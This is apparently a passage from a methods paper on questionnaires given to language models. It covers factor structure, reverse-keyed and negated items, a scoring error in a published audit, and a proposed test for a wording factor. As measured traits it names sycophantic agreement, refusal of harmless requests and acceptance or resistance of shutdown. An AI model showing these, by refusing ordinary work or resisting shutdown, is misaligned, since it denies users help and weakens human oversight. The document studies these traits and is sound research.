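Contreras's study is the closest existing one to a factor analysis of AI dispositions. It covers 12 tendencies that researchers have observed in AI assistants, such as flattering agreement and refusing harmless requests. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, of which 9 or 10 were reverse-keyed. The published reverse-keyed examples describe opposite behavior instead of adding "not" to a forward-keyed statement. For verbosity, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for"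 is forward-keyed, and "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question" is reverse-keyed.

Language models reviewed these 240 items informally but did not write them. Apparently no one has yet published a factor analysis of items that a language model wrote and reversed by negation.

The 25 models came from 17 developers and answered in March 2026. Contreras settled on five factors and kept 100 of the 240 items:

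| Factor | Items kept | What a high score means | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.972 |
| Deference | 26 | Stays within the request and withholds judgment | 0.974 |
| Guardedness | 16 | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | 0.936 |
| Boldness | 10 | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.930 |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.940 |

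The factors are very stable across runs. Contreras analysed runs 1–15 and runs 16–30 separately and found that Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional, was at least 0.957 for every factor. However, both halves contain the same 25 models, so a consistent reaction to wording would replicate just as well as a trait. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. At least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

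Parallel analysis had suggested 19 factors. Contreras attributed most of these to small method effects and chose five factors after comparing solutions with five to nine on fit, replication and ease of interpretation. Some of the discarded factors could have been wording factors, which contrast forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items. Choosing factors that are easy to interpret tends to exclude wording factors because they have no obvious meaning as dispositions.

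Many of the 19 factors may also have been noise. Twenty-five models can differ from one another in at most 24 independent ways, and 19 factors would use up most of them. Parallel analysis depends heavily on the assumed number of respondents. For random answers to 240 items, the largest eigenvalue is about 17 with 25 respondents but about 3.2 with 375, the number of rows in each half of the data. If the random comparison data had 375 independent rows, parallel analysis would have retained many factors that 25 respondents cannot support.

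Item selection could also hide a wording effect. Contreras dropped every item that loaded below 0.40 on its main factor or at 0.30 or more on another, a rule that may exclude items that reflect both a trait and their wording. Contreras also set each remaining item's scoring direction by the sign of its loading, since the five factors cut across the original 12 tendencies. If models treat a reversed statement like a forward one, this procedure scores it as forward, and the failure to reverse raises alpha instead of lowering it.

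On the 100 remaining items, the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers is at most 0.22 points on any factor. If Contreras calculated this gap in the same way as the agree bias, b is at most 0.11, well below the values for the 2023 models. That is reassuring about the average scores on this version of the test, but it doesn't rule out a wording factor. Opposite leanings in different models cancel out in an average, and the items most affected by wording may already have been removed.

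The boldness and verbosity subscales have almost no reversed items left, and Contreras recommends reading both as forward-only, even though nearly half of the original items were reverse-keyed. The reversed verbosity items may have failed to measure verbosity. A good assistant matches the length of its response to the question, so a talkative model might endorse that behavior as readily as a terse one. Such items would fit better on responsiveness, a broad "good assistant" factor with items from 11 of the 12 tendencies.

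Agreement bias may explain part of the high reliability of these two subscales. Boldness's alpha of 0.930 implies that its ten items correlate at about 0.57 on average, close to the 0.61 that Meyer and colleagues found on questionnaires with few or no reversed items. But bias is unlikely to fully explain the reliability of both subscales, because if boldness and verbosity each measured only a general readiness to agree, their items would have formed one factor instead of two.

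### Clean factors and actual behaviour

To check the scores against behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses from the same models to 20 everyday prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses on statements about the five factors. The statements came in forward or reverse wording at random, which should keep wording direction from biasing the comparison.

The models' own scores barely matched the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was 0.40 for verbosity, with an interval that includes zero, and between −0.14 and 0.18 for the other four traits. Claude Opus 4.6's own answers, for example, scored it as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

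Unreliable human ratings explain only part of this, because they still allowed correlations of up to 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, where they correlated at 0.63 with ratings by three language models but at −0.14 with the respondent models' own scores. The verbosity score also predicts the number of words in a model's responses poorly (0.12).

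The behavioural test has weaknesses too. It used only four prompts per factor, and with 25 models the confidence intervals are wide. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating stable factors and high alphas as proof that a test measures how models behave. Contreras also asked about the same 12 tendencies using 60 scenarios, each with four possible responses. The models' rankings on these scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on the rating items, with an average correlation of −0.07.

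Validating such a test against ratings by other language models would be risky. On responsiveness, the models' own scores correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons.

### An apparent wording effect from a scoring error

An apparent wording effect can also come from the analysis. The first version of *Plausible but Not Valid*, the August 2026 audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), contained the recoding error described at the start. In the audit, 37 models took the same survey. The researchers had flipped people's answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. Five of these items belong to an 18-item scale of attitudes towards change, and eight to a 15-item scale of engagement with change.

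For "I usually resist new ideas", the people's average was 1.86 before flipping and 4.14 after it. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.97. The model was 0.11 points from the human average but appeared to be more than two points away. Its results changed considerably when the researchers corrected the scoring for the October audit:

| Result for GPT-5.4 mini | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement compared with people, in human standard deviations | +1.29 | +0.21 |
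| Similarity to the human pattern of item correlations | 0.522 | 0.602 |
| Divergence from human answers on reverse-keyed items | 0.728 | 0.356 |
| Rank among the models | 1st of 37 | 10th of 36 |

The large agreement score had a second cause. The first version of the index subtracted the average answer to reverse-keyed items from the average answer to forward-keyed items. A model that agrees with everything scores zero on this index, while one that answers consistently scores high. Because the human answers were already flipped, models that followed the direction of the statements looked as if they agreed too much. The corrected index averages the answers to both sets of items before recoding, so it counts only a tendency to answer both in the same direction as agreement.

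Failing to reverse-score an item cannot create a factor within one sample, but it distorts comparisons between two samples and any statistic that adds items together. In the August audit, congruence between the models' factors and the human ones averaged 0.82 and 0.87 on the two questionnaires without the error, but only 0.55 and 0.46 on the two with it. A reader could easily have concluded that reversed items disrupt the factor structure of models' answers. The engagement-with-change scale is also less well validated than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

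The audit also reported that hierarchical omega, the share of the variance in total scores that comes from a general factor, was 0.93 lower for models than for people on engagement with change and 0.22 lower on attitudes towards change. The missing recoding alone could produce drops of about this size. Suppose every item loads at 0.7 on one factor. With correct recoding, the 15 loadings on the engagement scale add up, and omega is 0.94. Without it, seven positive loadings and eight negative ones nearly cancel, and omega is 0.06. On the 18-item attitudes scale, 13 positive and five negative loadings cancel only partly, and omega falls from 0.95 to 0.77. The drops in this example are 0.88 and 0.17.

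The general factor's share of the common variance, reported in the same analysis, also supports this explanation. It was higher for models than for people on all four questionnaires, by 0.08 to 0.13. Wrong signs do not affect this statistic because it squares each loading before adding, whereas omega adds the loadings first, so those with opposite signs cancel. The audit interpreted the two results as a sign that models reduce several attitudes to a single one, but that should have raised omega. Wrong signs would explain why a stronger general factor contributes almost nothing to the total score.

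Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė now recommend checking the direction of reversed items in both samples, and note that one item with a known answer, such as the one about resisting new ideas, is enough to reveal a mismatch. Researchers usually check correlations instead. Human answers to opposite-keyed items normally correlate negatively before recoding, so a positive correlation suggests that the answers have already been flipped. This check fails for language models because bias often makes their unflipped answers correlate positively. Researchers therefore need to record separately which items are reversed and whether their answers have already been flipped.

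### What remains after the correction

Correct recoding did not remove every difference between models and people. Before recoding, people's average answer was 2.00 points higher on forward-keyed items than on reverse-keyed ones, while the gap for the typical text-generating model in the October audit was 1.20. These models chose the midpoint more often than people did (38% of answers against 21%) and the ends of the scale much less often (3% against 27%). Such cautious answers shrink the gap even if a model understands every statement. A tendency to agree explains little of this difference, because the models agreed more than people with reverse-keyed statements but less with forward-keyed ones.

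A few decision models had a more specific problem. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed slightly less than people with forward-keyed statements but far more with reverse-keyed ones, so its average agreement with the two kinds differed by only 0.21 points. The researchers suggest that it answers most negated statements as if they were positive. But its average was 3.86 for "I usually resist new ideas", which contains no negation in its English translation, so the model may be missing the direction of statements in general, as careless people do.

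One such model can substantially change the result of an analysis across models. In the published figures, average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlate at only 0.11 across the 14 decision models before recoding, which would suggest that the models differ about equally in trait and bias. Without Microsoft-Decision-1, the correlation is 0.61, which would suggest that they differ mostly in bias. There are also fewer than 14 independent respondents, because two of the models are successive versions that gave the same rounded answer 98% of the time.

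## A test for a wording factor in model-written items

The reason to expect a wording factor in model-written tests is an argument with four premises:

1. Language models mostly reverse a statement by adding "not".
2. The models that answer the test differ in how they handle "not", and each handles it in much the same way from item to item.
3. These differences are unrelated to the disposition that the test measures.
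4. The researcher analyses plain and negated items together.

If all of this is true, the negated items share some variation that the disposition does not explain, and a factor analysis with enough respondents should find it.

Researchers can choose whether to pool the items, and they normally do. Contreras, for example, analysed all 240 statements together. Nobody has published a count of how often language models use "not" to reverse an item.

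Good evidence shows that models differ in how they handle negation, but it comes from other kinds of question. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" take an action. Four small open models agreed with the plain proposals 24% of the time and with the negated ones 23% of the time, so they mostly rejected both. Agreement between models fell from 73% on the plain proposals to 59% on the negated ones.

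The small models may have overlooked "not" or leaned towards disagreeing. A third form would help to separate the two explanations. For example, alongside the proposals that a hospital should or should not override a patient's refusal, the third would be that it should respect the refusal. A model that overlooks "not" would mostly agree with this, while one that leans towards disagreeing would often reject it too.

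Models also differ on reverse-keyed items in general. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) reports a separate factor analysis of each of five language models' answers to survey questions about learning habits. The reverse-keyed items loaded with the opposite sign for Claude and Gemini, but did not group with the intended trait for the other three models. One of those items, about finding it hard to pick out the main ideas in a text, contains no negation.

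The least examined premise is that how a model handles negation is unrelated to the disposition being measured. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) offers some support. American, Chinese and open-source models endorsed actions at similar average rates when the proposal was stated plainly (25%, 31% and 29%) and diverged mainly under negation. But averages for three groups are weak evidence about individual models, and results from Yoon and colleagues give reason to doubt the premise. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of negated questions on which a model repeated its original answer fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion. If larger models are also more willing to accept shutdown, negation handling is related to the disposition, and the trait factor will absorb part of the negation effect.

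### A crossed design

Nobody has yet carried out the design proposed here. Several language models receive the definition of a trait, write plain forward-keyed statements, and then reverse each one without being told how. Counting how many reversals use "not" shows whether the models prefer negation. The models then write whichever forms are missing, so that every content exists as "accept", "resist", "not accept" and "not resist". Twenty contents for each of four traits, in four forms, make 320 statements.

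At least one trait should be something developers have little reason to train, such as a liking for puzzles. A general reaction to the word "not" should appear on every trait, whereas a second attitude hidden in the shutdown items should not affect the puzzle items.

People who have not seen the scoring key then judge whether both statements in each pair could be true and whether both could be false. Their judgments separate contradictories from contraries and catch reversals that changed the meaning, such as "not always". Some contents should use contradictories and others contraries, which can both be false, because only contraries leave room for a truthful answer from the middle.

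Testing for a wording factor requires reversing items, because paraphrases in the same direction can miss it. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, all 16 models looked reluctant to use a tool when asked whether using it was a wise choice. At least 15 still looked reluctant under five rephrasings in the same direction, but only seven did under all three reversed wordings. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B switched under all three reversals, and their apparent caution was a preference for answering "No".

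The researcher puts each statement in a new conversation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found in their response logs that a model that had settled on an answer such as 4 early in a questionnaire tended to reuse it for later items with similar words. A model that saw all four forms together could also infer the purpose of the test and make its answers agree. The researcher repeats each question and averages the answers, or reads the answer probabilities directly where the developer provides them. In Contreras's study, the two methods gave almost identical scores (a correlation of 0.999) for the seven models that allowed both.

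The respondents are models from as many separately trained families as possible. They answer as themselves, because using characters played by one model would test something else.

The researcher has four averages for each model and trait, one per form. Meyer and colleagues measure the forward and reverse averages from the scale's midpoint, then estimate a respondent's bias as half their sum and the trait as half their difference. The researcher does this once for the plain statements and once for the negated ones. Respondent B from the earlier example, who reacts only to "not", has a bias of 0 on the plain statements (from answers of 4 and 2) and 1 on the negated ones (from 5 and 3), with the same trait level on both. Respondent A, who agrees too readily with everything, has a bias of 0.5 on both.

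The factor models come after this inspection. They build on the equation

x = kθ + b + uc + ε

where u is 1 for negated statements and 0 for plain ones, c is a model's extra agreement with negated statements, and the other symbols are as before. The simplest model contains only the traits, and a second adds the general bias b. The remaining candidates each add one thing to these:

- extra agreement, a factor that raises the raw answers to all negated statements
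- overlooking, a factor that affects only negated statements and changes sign with the key
- a word factor for each trait, which raises the plain statements and lowers the negated ones, or the reverse

With equal loadings, each candidate adds only one variance to estimate, or one per trait. Fitting the candidates to averages of several statements is best, because 50 models are too few to analyze 320 separate items. The researcher should also keep checking the two bias estimates directly, since extra agreement that correlates with general bias can look like a word factor.

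Finally, the researcher repeats the analysis on contents and developers that were not used to choose the model. Similar loadings in both halves are not enough, because chance can also produce them. In the audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the factors in models' answers about work performance closely matched the human ones, but the match expected by chance was also high. If "not" has no effect, "accept" and "not resist" are interchangeable, and so are "resist" and "not accept". To estimate the chance baseline in the crossed design, the researcher can therefore swap these labels at random within each content thousands of times and count how often a negation effect as large as the observed one appears.

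### A worked example

Suppose that the variance across models is 0.20 for the trait, 0.20 for the general bias and 0.15 for the extra agreement with negated statements, and that the three are unrelated. The table gives the covariances of the answers before recoding. Each entry, including those on the diagonal, is for two statements with different contents.

| | accept | resist | not resist | not accept |
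|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| resist | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| not resist | 0.40 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| not accept | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Two "accept" statements share the trait and the bias, so their covariance is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. "Accept" and "resist" statements are keyed in opposite directions, so the trait contributes −0.20 and the bias +0.20, and their covariance is 0. "Not resist" and "not accept" statements are also keyed in opposite directions, but they share the extra agreement, so their covariance is −0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.15. Subtracting the covariance of 0 for the plain pair leaves 0.15, the variance due to negation.

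The subtraction still works if the reaction to "not" is correlated with the trait, because their covariance has opposite signs in the two negated forms and cancels. But if the reaction is correlated with general bias, the result also includes twice their covariance. The researcher can estimate this covariance by averaging the entry for "accept" with "not accept" and the entry for "resist" with "not resist", then subtracting the entry for "accept" with "resist". In the example, it is 0.

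A test that uses only "not" to reverse statements contains just the "accept" and "not accept" statements. The covariance is 0.40 among the "accept" statements, 0.55 among the "not accept" statements and 0 between the two groups, so the two halves look like unrelated traits. The same three numbers would arise if "not" had no effect and the models' answers to negated statements were 17% more spread out, since 0.40 × 1.17² ≈ 0.55.

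Overlooking "not" can make the subtraction negative. Suppose there is no extra agreement, the average trait level is one point above the midpoint, and half the models read every "not" while the other half miss it in half of the negated statements. In the second group, right and wrong answers cancel, so their average answers to negated statements don't reflect the trait. On these statements, half the models therefore have trait values around 1 with a variance of 0.20, and the rest are all at 0. The variance of this mixture is 0.10 within the groups plus 0.25 between them, or 0.35. The covariance of "not resist" and "not accept" is then 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15, and the subtraction gives −0.15 instead of +0.15.

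If the average trait level is at the midpoint, the two groups have the same average and the variance is only 0.10. The subtraction then gives +0.10, which a researcher could mistake for extra agreement. The sign of the difference is thus not a safe guide on its own. Half the sum of the same-key and opposite-key covariances gives the variance of the bias, and half their difference gives the variance of the trait as it appears in the answers:

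| What happens on negated statements | Same key | Opposite keys | Bias variance | Trait variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of "not" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Extra agreement | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Overlooking, average trait at the midpoint | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Overlooking, average trait one point above | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Extra agreement with negated statements changes only the bias, while overlooking the negation changes only the trait. The two also produce different factors after recoding. When the average trait is off the midpoint, overlooking the negation makes all the negated statements move together, which is what most people would picture as a negation factor. Extra agreement makes "not resist" and "not accept" statements move in opposite directions.

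### What each result would mean

The table lists the main explanations. "Bias" and "trait" are the estimates from the plain and the negated halves of the test.

| Explanation | Bias | Trait | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General response bias | Varies between models but is the same in both halves | Same in both halves | Changing the answer labels alters it if the cause is the format |
| Extra agreement with "not" | Differs between the halves, by more in some models than in others | Same in both halves | The difference recurs on every trait |
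| Overlooked "not" | Same in both halves | Weaker or reversed in the negated half, to varying degrees | The same models repeat their answers to negated factual questions |
| Positions in the middle | Negative in the plain half and positive in the negated half | Same in both halves | Occurs only at middling trait levels and only with opposites that leave a gap |
| A real second trait | Opposite signs in the two halves, in either order | Same in both halves | Occurs at any trait level and helps to predict behaviour |
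| No wording effect | Hardly varies | Same in both halves | The sample was large enough to detect an effect |

Several rows can be true at once. Middle positions and a second trait are the hardest to tell apart, because both separate "accept" and "not accept" from "resist" and "not resist". Elkins and Chun considered whether middle positions could explain their result, since a model can reject both "should" and "should not" if it thinks an action is permitted but not required. Human coders found only one such judgment in 198 responses, so middle positions probably don't explain that result. They might be a better explanation for results from self-descriptions.

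One reason is that many statements mention feelings. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models high on this component were more likely to agree with statements about inner experience and less likely to give socially desirable answers. A model that denies having feelings rejects both "I enjoy being overseen" and "I dislike being overseen" and accepts both negations, so its score looks like that of someone neutral about oversight. Statements about conduct, such as "I would comply", should reduce this problem. Contreras wrote items about observable tendencies for a similar reason.

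The component could partly be a response bias, because Plisiecki and colleagues based each questionnaire's scoring on the pattern of answers rather than on its key. But a tendency to agree cannot fully explain the component, since items about friendship at work and emotional overwhelm correlated positively with it, while items about loneliness and impulsivity correlated negatively. Human raters scored the items on six properties, which together explained 22.1% of the variation in these correlations. The six properties did not include keying or negation, which would both be easy to add.

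### Obstacles

The most serious limit is the number of independent models. With the covariances of the worked example, 20 contents per form, a noise variance of 0.5 per answer and 50 independent models, the covariance difference of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.07. With 25 models the standard error is about 0.09, which is too imprecise. A better estimate is the variance of the differences between each model's negated bias and its plain bias, after removing the part due to noise. Its standard error is about 0.04 with 50 models and 0.05 with 25. These figures assume normally distributed differences and independent models, but models from the same developer are not independent. Contreras, using a different method, also estimates that about 50 models are needed, in that case to confirm a correlation of 0.40.

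Prior information could partly make up for a small sample. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026) used the text of questionnaire items to set expectations about loadings before fitting a factor model. With 50 human respondents, they matched the precision of a conventional analysis with 70 to 82. But these expectations also depend on how the researcher assigns items to factors, and Feng and colleagues warn that a tight prior can make an estimate more precise without making it correct. In a test of rival structures, such priors would favour whichever structure the researcher already believed in. It seems safer to use them only for the trait loadings, and to use the same ones in every competing model.

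Developers may also have trained every model to accept shutdown. If every model rates the "accept" statement 5, that statement has no variance and cannot correlate with any other. Plisiecki and colleagues removed items that did not vary between models. In a crossed design, removing only one form of a statement would unbalance the comparison, so the researcher should remove all four forms of that content and report how many were removed.

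Answers near the end of the scale also distort the remaining effects. Suppose a model answers 5 to "not resist" and 1 to "not accept", and then gains 0.6 points of extra agreement. The first answer is already at the top of the scale, so the answers become 5 and 1.6. The estimated bias is only 0.3, and the trait estimate falls from 2 to 1.7, so half of the extra agreement looks like overlooking.

Huang describes a related problem with binary answers. The probability of choosing a verdict is a logistic function of (θ ± m)/s, where θ is the model's stance from −1 to 1, m is its susceptibility to the wording, and s is small for models that answer decisively. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, changing the wording moves the probability by 0.76 when the model is undecided (θ = 0), but by only 0.002 when its stance is 0.8. A model that never changes its answer may therefore be just as susceptible as one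 that does. Contents on which models are less certain are more informative, and the researcher could look for them in a pilot study.

Yes/No tests need factor models for ordered categories, which need more data. If 95% of 50 models answer "Yes" to each of two statements, the correlation between the statements depends on two or three "No" answers to each. The researcher can partly avoid this problem by using the probability of "Yes", converted to log-odds, or by averaging over contents. Half of the questions should also replace "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels, to separate agreement with a statement from a bias toward the word itself. The negation should stay inside the statement, because a question that begins "Is it not correct that" can encourage agreement, as Hasan and colleagues note.

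Forced answers can also hide hesitation. In the study by Elkins and Chun, people coded a sample of the models' explanations and found that the agree-or-disagree answers had overcounted real endorsement by 38%, and that 13% of the explanations contradicted the model's own answer. Researchers can instead let models answer freely and have another model classify the answers. Huang found that two such judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, but Elkins and Chun's judge model turned abstentions into verdicts. The two findings may be compatible, since judges can agree on committed answers without recognising uncommitted ones. People should check a sample of the classifications.

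The four forms of a content also resemble each other simply because they share words and a situation. For example, "I would accept being switched off" and its negation have nearly all their words in common. The worked example avoids this problem by using only covariances between statements with different contents. A repeated verb can still create a small factor, though. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two statements containing "think" stood apart in the version with only forward-keyed items, and three containing "bored" or "boring" grouped together in the version with only opposites. The writers should therefore vary the verbs, so that "not" is the only word common to all the negated statements.

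### Comparing answers with item texts

A researcher can look for factors without any respondents by converting each statement into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and factoring the similarities between the embeddings. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, did this with a 50-item personality questionnaire. One of the five factors consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four traits. These items describe the absence of something, as in "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas", and their negated phrasing appears to be part of why they grouped together. The other eight reverse-keyed items fell into other factors.

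This looks very much like a wording factor, but it was found without anyone answering the items. It shows that negated statements resemble one another as texts, at least in one embedding model, but not whether a varied group of language models also answers them alike. Yanitski and Westbury compared their text similarities with the answers of 874,434 people and found a correlation of 0.46 across pairs of items. The similarities barely reflected the direction of keying. Opposite-keyed items from the same trait were about as similar (0.58) as items from different traits (0.57), although people answer such same-trait items in opposite ways.

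Text similarity is still useful as a control in the crossed design. For each pair of contents, the researcher computes the similarity of the plain statements and uses it to predict how strongly the models' answers covary. If answers to the negated statements covary in a way this similarity does not predict, shared topics and vocabulary are not the reason. The similarity must be computed from the plain statements because an embedding of a negated statement already reflects the "not", and controlling for it would remove some of the effect under study.

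Other parts of the method transfer badly. The usual cutoff for one measure of fit, the average size of the unexplained similarities, is about 0.08. The five-factor solution passed with 0.032, but solutions fitted to random embeddings passed more easily, with values between 0.012 and 0.013. The software's contradiction classifier could screen items before the human check, but it cannot replace people who know the difference between contraries and contradictories. It scored "I am the life of the party" against "I don't talk a lot" at −1.00, an almost certain contradiction, although someone could truthfully reject both statements.

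### Reporting on an existing set of items

Most researchers will have a finished set of items and no plans to write 320 new ones. They can still count how many statements fall into each combination of key and negation, and publish their rule for deciding whether words such as "unwilling" count as negation. A set that looks uncrossed may contain some negated forward-keyed items by accident, as the persona set about unobserved behaviour probably does. With a dozen or so items in each combination, the researcher can compute all four averages for every model, though differences in content will make the averages harder to interpret.

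Researchers should report the averages before recoding, the number of valid answers behind each average, and the number of items and models that showed no variation. They should also state which answers they flipped. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected the recoding in their audit, the component of their index that compares reliability with the human data rose for every combination of model and questionnaire, by a median of 0.11.

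If every reverse-keyed item in the set is negated, a second factor shows only a difference between plain forward-keyed items and negated reverse-keyed items. The data are not enough to attribute that difference to the word "not" or to agreement. Removing the negated items and repeating the analysis does not help here, because no reverse-keyed items would remain. It is worth doing if some reverse-keyed items are not negated, but the covariances among the negated items are more informative than a change in the total score.

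Adding a few test items would often settle more than further analysis. Ten new statements with "resist" and ten with "not resist", given to the same models in the same format, would fill the two empty cells for one trait. Even with a handful of models, they would show whether the average answer shifts when "not" appears. Finding a factor would still take several dozen models. Studies can help reach that number by publishing their answers item by item, so that others can add models to the same table.
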